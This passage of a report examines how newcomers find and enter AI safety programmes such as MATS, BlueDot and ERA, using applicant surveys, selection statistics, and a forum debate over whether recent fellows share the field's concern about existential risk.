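The respondents were volunteers, and their number halved from 558 in 2023 to 279 in 2024. Most weren't entrants to AI safety, since only about 15% in each survey worked or studied in AI at all. But their answers do show that a fan novel Yudkowsky had finished nearly ten years earlier was still bringing people to LessWrong after ChatGPT. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people who went on to a safety fellowship.

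### How applicants hear of a fellowship

Applicants to MATS are much closer to the newcomers this report covers. Ryan Kidd listed the main sources of applicants for one round, from largest to smallest: personal recommendations, posts on X, AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, and AI safety student groups. He was replying to a late December 2024 essay that described EA student clubs as the main way into alignment research, so the round was probably the one for winter 2024–25.

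Kidd gave no percentages, so we can't tell how far the first source was ahead of the sixth. But BlueDot's figures from the same year support his top result, since about half the applications for its March 2024 course came through personal recommendations. If friends and colleagues matter most for both a competitive fellowship and a part-time course, the result probably isn't peculiar to one form.

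Kidd's six sources include no newspaper, podcast or YouTube channel, but this is only weak evidence against the media explanation. A newspaper story about human extinction doesn't usually mention a fellowship such as MATS, so even if the news had alarmed every applicant, they would still have had to hear about the program elsewhere. Kidd's ranking is good evidence of how applicants found MATS, but very weak evidence of what first interested them in AI safety.

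Student groups came last of the six, although university groups had led the Coefficient Giving survey of 2023. This may be partly because a group can influence someone for two years without being where they heard of MATS. If the group's organiser tells a member to apply, the member will probably tick "personal recommendation". MATS applicants also include many people who left university long ago.

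For its summer 2023 round, MATS tried to reach the public directly by posting on Twitter and getting Robert Miles to mention the fellowship on his YouTube and TikTok channels. Kidd wrote that MATS had expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. Applications were still open when he wrote this, and people often apply in the last few days.

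The round's final total of 461 applicants looks like an influx, but it's hard to say where it came from. MATS had also advertised more to student groups, because those groups had been growing, and the applications arrived in the same spring as the pause letter. Kidd promised updated applicant statistics after the deadline. A breakdown of the 461 by source would show whether Miles's viewers applied late or hardly applied at all.

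Other programme reports are less helpful. ARENA, a course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research, published a long account of its autumn 2024 round. It chose 33 participants from about 350 applicants. ARENA reported their degrees, current jobs and average ratings of the exercises and teaching, but not how they had heard of the course. In May 2026 MATS summarised 31 analyses of its applicants across five rounds, and none of the main findings was about where they came from.

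ARENA asked participants on the first and last days of its course how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them. The average rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10, and two people became less confident. So most participants had largely made up their minds before they arrived. When ARENA asked what they had gained most from the course, the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people. A participant who later names ARENA as a decisive influence may well be thinking of those people, or of the new skills, more than of any change of mind.

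The usual question also works badly for people who have applied before, who made up about a quarter of MATS applicants in summer 2026. If one of them says a friend told them about MATS, that conversation may have happened two years earlier.

### What BlueDot's applicants meant by "LinkedIn"

Many people who applied to BlueDot in 2024 said they had heard about a course "from LinkedIn", and the staff couldn't agree on how many of them to credit to advertising. So Jones asked everyone who had applied between mid-April and mid-July and had given that answer without further detail. The options were an advertisement, someone else's post, a message, "can't remember" and "other".

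BlueDot asked 125 people how they had come across the course. Of the 51 who replied, 47 could remember. Of those 47, 26 had seen a post by someone else, 15 (32%) had seen an advertisement, and one had seen a job advertisement for teaching staff. The other five had found the course in other ways, such as by searching LinkedIn or noticing the certificate on someone's profile.

The 32% is rough because only 47 people answered. If they were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 20% and 46%. They weren't, because another 74 people didn't reply. Someone who remembers a colleague's enthusiastic post may be more willing to answer a questionnaire than someone who half-noticed an advertisement.

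The share who came through an advertisement would be 12% (15 out of 125) if none of the people who didn't answer or had forgotten came that way, and 74% (93 out of 125) if all of them did. BlueDot's claim that it could attribute "at least 32%" of these applications to paid advertising is therefore too strong.

The sample is still good enough to show that BlueDot should credit some of the vague "LinkedIn" answers to its advertising budget, but not all of them, since at least 31 of the 125 said they had come some other way. That may have been all the staff needed to decide how to spend next month's budget.

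The survey is much less useful for explaining the surge. It left out applicants who had already specified a post or an advertisement on the form, so it doesn't give the share for LinkedIn as a whole. It also included applicants to BlueDot's biosecurity course. Jones points out that the result depends on how much BlueDot was spending at the time. BlueDot had recently expanded its advertising on LinkedIn, so the share could have been quite different six months earlier.

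Asking again didn't remove the ambiguity either. The most common answer, a post by someone other than BlueDot, could mean a close friend's post, which would support the explanation based on personal contacts, or a stranger's, which would support the one based on media. BlueDot had no reason to separate the two, because it paid for neither.

### One answer, several explanations

Posts on X, the second-largest source in Kidd's ranking, are similarly ambiguous. An applicant could have seen a post from a friend, from a researcher they had never met, or from MATS itself, which had promoted an earlier round there. Each of the three explanations could account for some of those applicants, but the ranking doesn't show how many.

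The answer "80,000 Hours" is even harder to interpret. In 2024 its advisers held 1,317 calls, while its website had 6.6 million visits, people spent about 375,000 hours on its podcast, and it gave away more than 32,000 books. Only a small minority of the people who name 80,000 Hours can have talked to an adviser, so for most of them it was more a publisher than a personal contact.

80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. Its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. Advertising may therefore explain some of its growth in the EA Survey. But in spring 2025 the organisation concluded that its advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. If most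 of the people the advertisements attracted did nothing more than subscribe, the advertising would raise the figures for first exposure more than the number of entrants.

Podcasts raise a similar problem. When the 2018 EA Survey came out, one reader pointed out that William MacAskill had gone on Sam Harris's and Joe Rogan's shows to promote his book "Doing Good Better" while working for organisations in the movement. A listener's first source could therefore be the podcast, the book or MacAskill's employer. The researchers agreed that the employer deserved some credit, but respondents had written in the podcast when they could have ticked the book or 80,000 Hours. A listener can rightly credit the show even when a funder rightly credits the publicity campaign that put MacAskill on it.

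Survey results can leave out the role of courses entirely. An organiser of EA Estonia said that more than 80% of its members had found effective altruism through its introductory course or become involved because of it. But the organiser couldn't tell which answer those members would choose in the EA Survey, because the group advertised the course on Facebook and assigned articles from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, and about a third of participants had come on a friend's recommendation. The survey did have an option for educational courses, but more than three-quarters of the people who explained that choice meant a university course or Peter Singer's online one. Those who had taken a group's course mostly ticked "EA group", and only 9 of the 111 people who explained that answer mentioned such a course.

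Survey respondents also misremember. In the 2018 survey, six people said they had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before 80,000 Hours existed. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, four people said both that they had joined within the past five years and that they had been there since the site began in 2009. These numbers are small, but they include only mistakes that contradict a known date. If Ruth misremembered whether the podcast came before the newspaper, nobody would notice.

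The results also depend on who runs the survey. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61% considered it the greatest influence on their careers. In Coefficient Giving's survey a year later, 20% of respondents put it among their top four influences. The figures don't conflict, because the two groups were very different, but someone could cite the first to show that 80,000 Hours mattered a great deal, or the second to show that it mattered only moderately. The wording of the question matters as well. Of the same 80,000 Hours users, 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their plans, but only 7% named it as the greatest influence.

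*empirical data on how teenagers hear about ea* shows both effects among 63 British teenagers who had taken part in programmes run by Leaf and had heard of effective altruism. The most common first or main sources were Leaf itself, another programme called Non-Trivial, and school. Among all the sources the teenagers mentioned, Leaf and friends were the most common. Leaf would have come first under almost any counting rule, because everyone in the sample had taken part in its programmes. 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and podcasts seemed to matter less than in the EA Survey, which reaches mostly adults already in the movement.

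For these reasons, small differences between sources in any of these surveys mean very little, but the large results hold up. LessWrong's share as a first source fell by about three-quarters or more, too much to be explained by any plausible confusion between categories. Personal recommendations ranked first at both MATS and BlueDot, and if anything the forms undercount them, since some recommendations from friends are recorded under "X" and "LinkedIn". This supports the view that personal contacts explain the last step into a programme. The figures on the first step cover only effective altruism or a single forum, and the media explanation remains largely untested.

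### Asking why now

Programmes could fill part of the gap by asking applicants where and in what year they first came across the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, and whether somebody had pointed them to it. Ruth would answer that she found it in a newspaper in 2023 and that nobody had pointed her to it. No existing form would have recorded that. If most first-time applicants gave similar answers, the media explanation would look much stronger.

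Knowing where applicants first heard about AI risk, however, would not show why they applied when they did. Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda both read the Harry Potter story years before they thought of working on AI safety. Many recent applicants may also have known about the danger for a long time and applied only when a friend pushed them or someone offered them a salary. The three explanations differ on what changed after 2022, so choosing between them requires asking applicants what changed for them.

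Entrants can't be expected to know for certain what would have happened without the influence they name. If that influence was a programme, following up applicants who only just got in and comparing them with those who only just missed is a better check than memory. In 2026 a commenter suggested that MATS go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months when there might be only a few years left. Neither objection applies to following up people MATS has already rejected. But this kind of comparison can't measure the effect of a newspaper, because nobody knows who nearly read it.

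Finding out where entrants heard about AI safety and what moved them requires asking them. One possible place to ask is an existing census of people who want to reduce risks from AI, which now runs through the 80,000 Hours website and reaches beyond any single programme. But *fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing* collects people's names and offers their answers to organisations that are hiring. Few people would tell a possible employer that they had applied because they lost their job or because the pay was good.

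An anonymous form would work better. Several programmes could send it to all their applicants, including those they rejected, after making their decisions. It could ask, "Why did you apply this year, and not two years ago?" It should leave a blank space for the answer before showing any list, since Open Philanthropy found in 2020 that a list could change the ranking substantially. Answers from people who had only just heard of the danger, or had changed their minds because of the news, would count towards the media explanation. Being persuaded by a friend, a group or a course would count towards personal contacts. A new programme, an advertisement, better pay or a layoff would count towards money and places. People who were still at school two years ago could say so.

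## Who the applicants are and who gets in

Ryan Kidd said in late 2024 that undergraduates had made up only about 20% of MATS fellows over the previous four or so rounds. About half of the fellows tended to be students of some kind, and the other half were working professionals.

Those figures are for fellows, and applicants could be quite different. MATS's reports on its 2023 rounds contain little about applicants beyond how many there were, so only the people who got in can be compared for the period around ChatGPT's release.

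### Fellows before and after ChatGPT

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Their degrees can be compared with those in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (by Rocket, Gil and colleagues) and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

| MATS fellows | First four rounds | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
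| Bachelor's degree or less | 40% | 37% | 41% |
| Master's | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Doctorate | 20% | 23% | 28% |
| Students | – | about a third | almost half |

The first column counts only finished degrees, while the other two also count degrees in progress. Summer 2023 belongs to both periods because it was the last of the four early rounds and took applications in the spring of the pause letter. Still, the mix of degrees barely changed. The doctoral share rose by five percentage points between the last two rounds, or four people in a group of about 60. The number of students rose more, from about 18 to about 30.

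Many of these fellows were already on their way into the field. In the summer 2023 group, who could give several answers, half said that without MATS they might have spent the summer doing research on their own, and 46% said they might have taught themselves new skills. The next winter, MATS asked fellows for their single most likely alternative. The most common answer was alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, while 13% chose alignment research with a mentor and 21% chose working at a technology company on something else. This roughly matches what MATS told applicants it wanted, which was someone who already knew as much as a person who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course.

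In May 2023, MATS said that about 10% of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers and that it hoped the share would rise. But its advertising relied on the rest of the AI safety community to reach such senior people, and MATS admitted that the community didn't seem to be reaching them.

Ties to effective altruism are harder to compare. A good baseline is ML Safety Scholars, a summer course that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 90% of the 63 graduates had some previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety. About half lived in the United States, and 78% were men. Another 41 students dropped out, women more often than men, so the starting group was less male.

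The closest later comparison is ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, which has short biographies of 30 people. About half name an earlier AI safety group, course or fellowship, but only one mentions effective altruism. This fits Bergal's impression that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. It's weak evidence, though, because people choose what to put in a biography, and some may have left out effective altruism after the collapse of FTX.

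### Applicants since 2024

Figures on who applies to MATS start with the summer 2024 round. They come from the May 2026 analyses of MATS's application records. Those analyses are on a website without MATS branding. On its own site, MATS confirms the size of the summer 2026 round and that it evaluates applicants in several stages, but doesn't give the detailed figures.

| Applicants to MATS | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Women, among those who gave their gender |
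|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 44% | 32% | 20% | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 35% | 32% | 8% (a quarter of answers missing) | 31% |

MATS's own table shows applicants becoming more formally qualified up to winter 2025–26, although MATS interprets these figures as a slow move towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications. Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the number of applicants with only a bachelor's degree fell from about 520 to about 450, while the number at doctoral level rose from about 240 to about 360. The shift isn't seasonal, because the summers of 2024 and 2025 differ in the same way.

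The reported doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, probably because of an error in the data, since that round's percentages add up to only 75%. If everyone in the missing 25% had a doctorate, the true share would be 33%, the highest yet. The surge of 2024 and 2025 therefore seems to have brought MATS more people with research training, rather than many curious students.

More women are applying too. Their number more than tripled, from 126 in winter 2024–25 to 430 in summer 2026, while the number of men rose from 377 to 918. These counts leave out roughly four in ten applicants, who didn't give their gender. Selection hardly changes the balance. Across the four rounds in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* combined, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the mentors' standard. Women did slightly better than men in both winters and slightly worse in both summers,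 but all of these differences could be due to chance.

Applicants' countries are missing from these tables, but MATS says that roughly half of its fellows are international.

### Three stages

MATS first reviewed applications centrally in its summer 2026 round. Before that, each mentor or group of mentors mostly handled its own.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out only those who clearly fell short, about one in ten. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications, and MATS used the grades to remove about 60% of them. In the third stage, mentors read the applications to their own projects, set tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. In total, 189 people were ranked by at least one mentor's project, and MATS made offers to two-thirds of them.

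The second stage removed the most applicants, and its scoring can put career-changers at a disadvantage. On the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS kept the full research score if an applicant's experience matched the projects they had applied to, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

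Suppose two applicants have the same grades for research, technical skills and soft skills, but one did her research in a distant field. Her research counts for 30% of the total instead of 50%, so she ends up 20% behind. To catch up, she would need technical and soft skills 40% better than the other applicant's. This may be fair, since a fellow has only 12 weeks to produce something. But a physicist or biologist with an impressive record would start well behind someone with a decent record in machine learning.

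Applicants who knew the field's concerns were also more likely to succeed. The form asked applicants to put AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the people in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Most of that gap arose before mentors saw the applications. The number of kinds of AI safety activity people listed barely predicted who would do well. A newcomer who has read widely may therefore be no worse off than someone with a string of courses and clubs.

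### What a referee is worth

Applicants could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. This difference doesn't by itself show that outsiders need an insider to vouch for them.

Part of the gap arises because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom were out of the process before completing a full application. Mentors ranked three of the 412. Excluding them all raises the figure to 8.9% for people whose referees were all from elsewhere.

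It's also unclear how much naming a referee helped. Someone who can name a referee at an AI safety organisation has probably worked with that person, and so is likely to have relevant research to show and a good idea of what mentors want. Mentors might have ranked the same people without seeing the referees' names, but they did see them in the third stage, so a familiar name may also have helped.

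By that stage, having a referee at an AI safety organisation was a poor predictor of which empirical applicants mentors would rank. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, guessing which was which from this alone would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the number and type of all their referees would raise that to about 63%.

MATS concludes that referees add little to what the rest of the application shows. That's plausible, but this test can't establish it, because the model included only information about referees. Comparing applicants with the same scores for research and technical skill would have been a better test. MATS reports a comparison closer to that one, using the ratings mentors gave fellows during earlier programmes. Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation received slightly higher ratings, but other parts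 of their applications accounted for most of the difference.

Applicants with a referee from an ordinary company outside AI did worst, and mentors ranked only 4.4% of them. The written summary says that government and policy referees counted against applicants too, but in the table beside it, mentors ranked 12.2% of applicants with such a referee and 8.3% of the rest. A government official changing careers may therefore have a better chance than a manager from a bank.

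MATS's own advice is consistent with a modest role for referees. MATS lists credible references among the marks of its strongest candidates, along with a research record and a clear commitment to the mission. For its winter 2027 round, it contacts referees for only some applicants who reach the second stage.

### How well the selectors choose

Outsiders' worse odds would matter less if selectors could reliably spot the best people. BlueDot tested how well it had judged applicants to its March 2024 alignment course. Reviewers had graded them from "strong no" to "strong yes", mostly on their answers to three open questions, and Jones checked how those admitted had done.

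| Participants in BlueDot's March 2024 course | "Strong yes" | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Produced a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in the first row is too large to attribute easily to chance. Jones suspects that two things cancelled out in the other rows. The "strong yes" participants were often keener, but they were also busier, and some with senior jobs saw no need for a project because they already did similar work.

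The comparison included only people BlueDot had accepted, so it doesn't show that BlueDot would have done as well by choosing applicants at random. Rejected applicants might have done much worse. But when Jones looked up a few of them, he thought BlueDot should probably have accepted them. They had shown strong skills in their applications, and by then they were either seriously trying to enter the field or already in it.

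The reviewers unintentionally favoured people from the older route. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course through LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Reviewers didn't consider where applicants had heard of the course, but Jones thinks they may have preferred the first two groups because those applicants already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had worked out how they might contribute. He also looked at the applications of good participants whom reviewers had nearly rejected, and found that the main weakness was a vague plan.

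The reviewers may have been right about LessWrong, since 30% of its readers on the course produced a high-quality project, far above average. But the few Rational Animations viewers who got in attended most reliably, with 45% missing at most one session. Video may bring in many unsuitable applicants along with a few very good ones, whom reviewers could easily miss if they read the forms quickly.

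BlueDot also learned which kinds of people did well. Doctoral students produced high-quality projects most often (27%), while postdocs and professors did so least often (6%). Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and the few school pupils 4.5. Jones decided to favour doctoral students in the next round and to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates.

He also found that 94% of the strongest participants came from countries with an average income above $20,000, compared with 81% of the rest. He chose not to select by country, partly because it seemed unfair and partly because the gap might be caused by something as simple as bad internet connections.

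*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of the participants in the next course finished a project, up from 36%, and that 56% of those projects were high-quality, up from 42%. So the share of participants who produced a high-quality project rose from about 15% to 28%. Better selection may have helped, but BlueDot had also changed the course.

MATS has had similar trouble with its coding test. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the fellows it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Yet across three rounds, fellows' scores had almost no connection with how mentors later rated their work. Hardly anyone with a bad score got in, so the test may still be useful for ruling people out. But it can't do much to distinguish between good candidates, and a self-taught programmer from another field might fail it for lack of practice at such tests.

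MATS estimates that everything in an application explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, though its figures for individual rounds range from 8% to 34%. With several good candidates for every place, who gets in must often depend on chance.

### Programmes for experienced people

Some programmes now look specifically for experienced professionals. BlueDot Impact keeps its courses part-time because it expects its preferred applicants to already have demanding jobs. The Lateral Workshop admits only experienced professionals.

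The workshop's applicants had the necessary experience, but most of the unsuccessful ones, according to Jacob, lacked a grasp of the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Many others wrote about present-day harms, or about risks that Jacob considers real but better suited to neighbouring fields. Jen's callers from LinkedIn had been similar.

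Jacob advises people to catch up by reading LessWrong, listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast and studying the scenarios of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". So a mid-career professional who first heard about AI risk on the news may well have to do the same reading as people who came by the older route before a workshop for outsiders will accept them. Jacob doesn't think this takes very long. He also warns against guessing at the "correct" answers, which some applicants had evidently tried to do. Reviewers must find it hard to tell which applicants have come to share the field's priorities and which have only learned to recite them.

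The organisers also looked for signs of commitment that required sacrifice, such as time off work to study or a Saturday reading group. A parent with a full-time job would find these harder to show than a student would. Applications written by language models did badly because they made good candidates sound like everyone else.

Experienced outsiders do get into ordinary fellowships, at least in governance. ERA's 2025 group included a former American diplomat, a specialist in nuclear safeguards, a lawyer who had trained as an engineer, and a man who had spent 13 years in analytics at Meta. None of the four mentions an earlier AI safety programme. All four were on the two governance tracks, which had 21 of the 30 fellows. The technical track was mostly doctoral students, undergraduates and people who had already done some safety research.

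Employers seem more willing than selective programmes to overlook a late start. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several of them thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough background for someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research jobs. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was plenty.

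These employers found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. An outsider is quite likely to have one of those qualities. A single job can attract hundreds of applicants, but perhaps few of them combine the skill with knowledge of AI safety.

The respondents also urged people to publish their work and go to events, which favours applicants who live near Berkeley, London or Washington. 80,000 Hours described the survey to job hunters in a newsletter that promotes its own job board, so it had a reason to emphasise the encouraging answers. The survey records what employers say they want. Data on the last few people each employer hired, and what those people had done before, would be more convincing.

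### After a rejection

MATS turned down about 2,000 people in summer 2026. Of these, 615 had reached the mentor stage, but no mentor ranked them. Rejected applicants complain that programmes leave them with no idea what to do next. One of them collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in 2026. A few of the letters were only a couple of sentences long. Nearly all encouraged people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses.

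The collector's main objection was that most programmes send the same rejection letter to everyone. Applicants who just missed a place need to be told so, and those who applied for technical research but would be better at policy need to be told that instead. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has seven versions of its letter and invites some overqualified applicants to teach. The Lateral Workshop wrote separately to applicants who narrowly missed a place, and Jacob published his notes and a list of other programmes for the rest.

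Detailed feedback takes time that small organisations may not have. A reader of the collection said feedback can also create legal risk if it suggests unlawful discrimination. They thought programmes should at least give more feedback to applicants who get further in the process, since those applicants have put in more work and general advice is less useful to them.

Reapplying to MATS may be worthwhile. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of this gap to returning applicants passing the early stages more often, and says that mentors then treated the two groups much alike. Its figures don't really support that. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers.

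But people who came close the first time are probably the most likely to try again, so the advice may not work for everyone who gets it. MATS can't yet tell how much returning applicants improved, because it didn't ask them on its form when they had last applied or how far they had got.

### Outsiders among the successful

Whether outsiders get in depends on what they lack, but many people without connections in the field do. Of the 189 people MATS mentors ranked in summer 2026, about three-quarters had no referee at an AI safety organisation, and just over half (102) had never applied to MATS before. If those 102 were as likely as the rest to get an offer, about 68 first-time applicants got one, which is more than the total number of places in the summer 2023 research phase. First-time applicants had poor odds, but so many applied that they still took a large share of the places.

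Applicants who haven't absorbed the field's ideas mostly don't get in. Reviewers at BlueDot, MATS and the Lateral Workshop all favoured people who already thought about AI risk in roughly the way the field does, even though BlueDot is meant for beginners. This selectivity is partly a result of the surge in applications. In 2022, BlueDot's alignment course could still offer places to about three-quarters of applicants, with 342 offers from 450 applications, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*.

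Programme data also make the division look sharper than it is, because they record people only when they apply. Kyle O'Brien, one of ERA's technical fellows in 2025, had been an engineer at Microsoft for five years. In 2022 he read a paper about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, became involved in effective altruism, and began doing research on nights and weekends. He lost his job in 2025 and turned to safety research full-time. By the time he became a fellow, he had finished a contract with the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, so he would have looked like an insider on an application form.

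## Whether newcomers share the field's original concern, and whether they need to

Before ChatGPT, people usually came to AI safety because they thought advanced AI might kill everyone. The field had few jobs and little prestige, so there weren't many other reasons to come. Today a machine-learning engineer can apply for a safety fellowship because the research is interesting, or because it might lead to a job at Anthropic. She may do good work without believing that AI could cause human extinction, or even knowing the argument for it.

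Some people fear that if enough newcomers are like her, the field will drift towards whatever rich employers want. They call this dilution, and the fear predates the surge. Kidd recalls in *AI safety undervalues founders* that an influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would lower the quality of the field. He admits he doesn't really understand this concern. If outreach brings in weak candidates, he argues, funders and selective programmes can turn them down, and forums can moderate their posts. Even if the average quality of researchers fell, he expects a bigger field would achieve more in total.

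One reader answered with the idea of an "Eternal September". The name comes from Usenet, a discussion network where newcomers arrived each September with the new university year until 1993, when they began arriving all the time. A group that grows slowly can pass on what it knows to new members, who then teach the next ones, but a group that grows too fast can't keep this up. The reader added that selection takes experts' time, and that a very large number of applications makes them overlook more good people. Weak members can also hold back strong ones in a local group, long before any fellowship has to choose between them.

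At McAleese's growth rate of 40% a year, the field gains roughly two newcomers for every five people already in it. That seems slow enough for most new staff to learn from colleagues. This is harder in courses and fellowships, where nearly everyone is new.

### The argument under Kidd's essay

Oliver Habryka, who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, didn't think selection could solve the problem. He wrote that people a programme tries to keep out will feel they deserve its resources and will work against its efforts to judge them. He compared this to a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. In the worst case, groups of people try to worsen the field's judgement so they can get in.

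Kidd replied that this hadn't been his experience. MATS had raised its standard in every round for four years, and he didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it.

Habryka was astonished. He thought the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several rounds, and claimed that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones, but said they contributed less to the field.

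Kidd pointed to MATS's falling acceptance rate and to consistent rises in mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores. He said the claim about half the fellows was incorrect in his experience. But he agreed that fellows had probably moved towards running experiments and away from reading about strategy, and thought this was good. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows had shown more interest in its seminars.

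Habryka then suggested that the ratings had risen because the mentors had changed. If MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted only machine-learning skill, and had learned to find people who had it, ratings would rise even if fellows understood less about the danger. He thought money pushed MATS this way, because the employers with the most to spend want machine-learning researchers, and their jobs attract the most applicants.

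Kidd said this reading of the ratings was basically correct, and called it "a feature, not a bug". Many mentors cared mainly about research ability. Most of the technical mentors whom Habryka himself rated highly did too, and they thought people could learn strategy on the job. In an older comment, Kidd had described the ideal MATS applicant as strongly motivated to reduce global catastrophic risk, so his emphasis may have shifted along with the mentors'.

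Habryka agreed that people can often learn strategy and research judgement at work, but he worried about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk. This seems to be the real disagreement, because someone who learns at work to choose better experiments may still take a better-paid job that increases the risk.

A third participant, a MATS mentor, doubted that caring about existential risk was the right way to select technical researchers. The mentor preferred people who badly wanted to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about the risk was only sometimes a good sign of that. But the mentor wasn't happy with recent fellows by this standard either. Most projects at the latest MATS poster session had looked shallow to the mentor, perhaps because fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show employers. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship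 with the researcher Owain Evans mostly sitting and thinking, and had chosen the next group of fellows for their willingness to do the same.

Habryka softened his position in reply, saying he had been thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone. He held this view much less strongly for the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme devoted to understanding intelligence. Then someone with no doctorate or coding skills, who had considered applying to MATS, described how hard it was to find a mentor who would let a fellow just think. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

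### Testing the claims about MATS

A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that fellows are getting better in every way. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 95 or so applicants in summer 2022 were deeply worried about extinction, and that MATS ignored this when choosing. About 13 of its 31 fellows would have been worried. Now suppose that only a tenth of the 2,300 or so applicants in summer 2025 were as worried. That is 230 people, almost six times as many as before, and enough to fill all 100 or so places twice if MATS had selected for worry. But if MATS still ignored motives, only about 10 of its fellows would be among them. The acceptance rate would have fallen steeply and technical skill could have risen a great deal, but there would be fewer worried fellows than in 2022.

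The falling rate is little support for Habryka either. He wrote that a rising rate would have counted against him, because it would suggest fewer people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons. The rate did rise in summer 2026, but probably because MATS had added places, so this hardly counts against him. Kidd's other figures are also weak evidence. Coding scores barely predict fellows' later ratings, and those ratings come from a changing group of mentors. Habryka wanted to see the ratings broken down by mentor, which would be a much better test.

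The claim that half the fellows couldn't explain the risk is based on Habryka's impressions, and Kidd denies it based on his own. Kidd has probably met more of the fellows, but he also runs the programme.

Another commenter, who had been a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, took a middle view. They said some people in the 2025 group weren't particularly concerned about existential risk or seemed never to have thought about it. Most were very concerned, though, and in an informal poll a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". The commenter recalls that few fellows in either round focused intensely on extinction. MATS required an online safety course before the 2023 round but not before the 2025 one, so the later fellows could easily have known less about safety without being less concerned.

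This fellow thought that quality had dropped slightly, and that the 2023 group had included more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. If a few outstanding people do most of the work that matters, such a group could achieve more than a later group with higher average ability. Kidd could then be right about technical ability and Habryka about contributions to the field.

Part of the change may have had little to do with ChatGPT or salaries. One reader guessed that the first rounds of MATS drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for such a programme, and that MATS then had to recruit people who were newer to the subject. Those people would know less of the argument at the start, but we can't infer much from that about what they will believe after a few years in the field.

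### Does it matter what they believe?

The obvious danger is that people without the concern will use their training to make AI more capable. Kidd estimated that about 80% of MATS alumni work on AI safety and only about 2% work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. In MATS's career data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, which would put about 10% of alumni in capabilities work of some kind. Both figures can be right if most of those people work outside the leading companies. Neither is much evidence about the newest fellows, who have had little time to change jobs.

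About 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and people disagree about whether this is good. Kidd wants more people doing such work at Anthropic, but Habryka thinks that working inside the leading AI companies has pressured many safety researchers to understate the danger.

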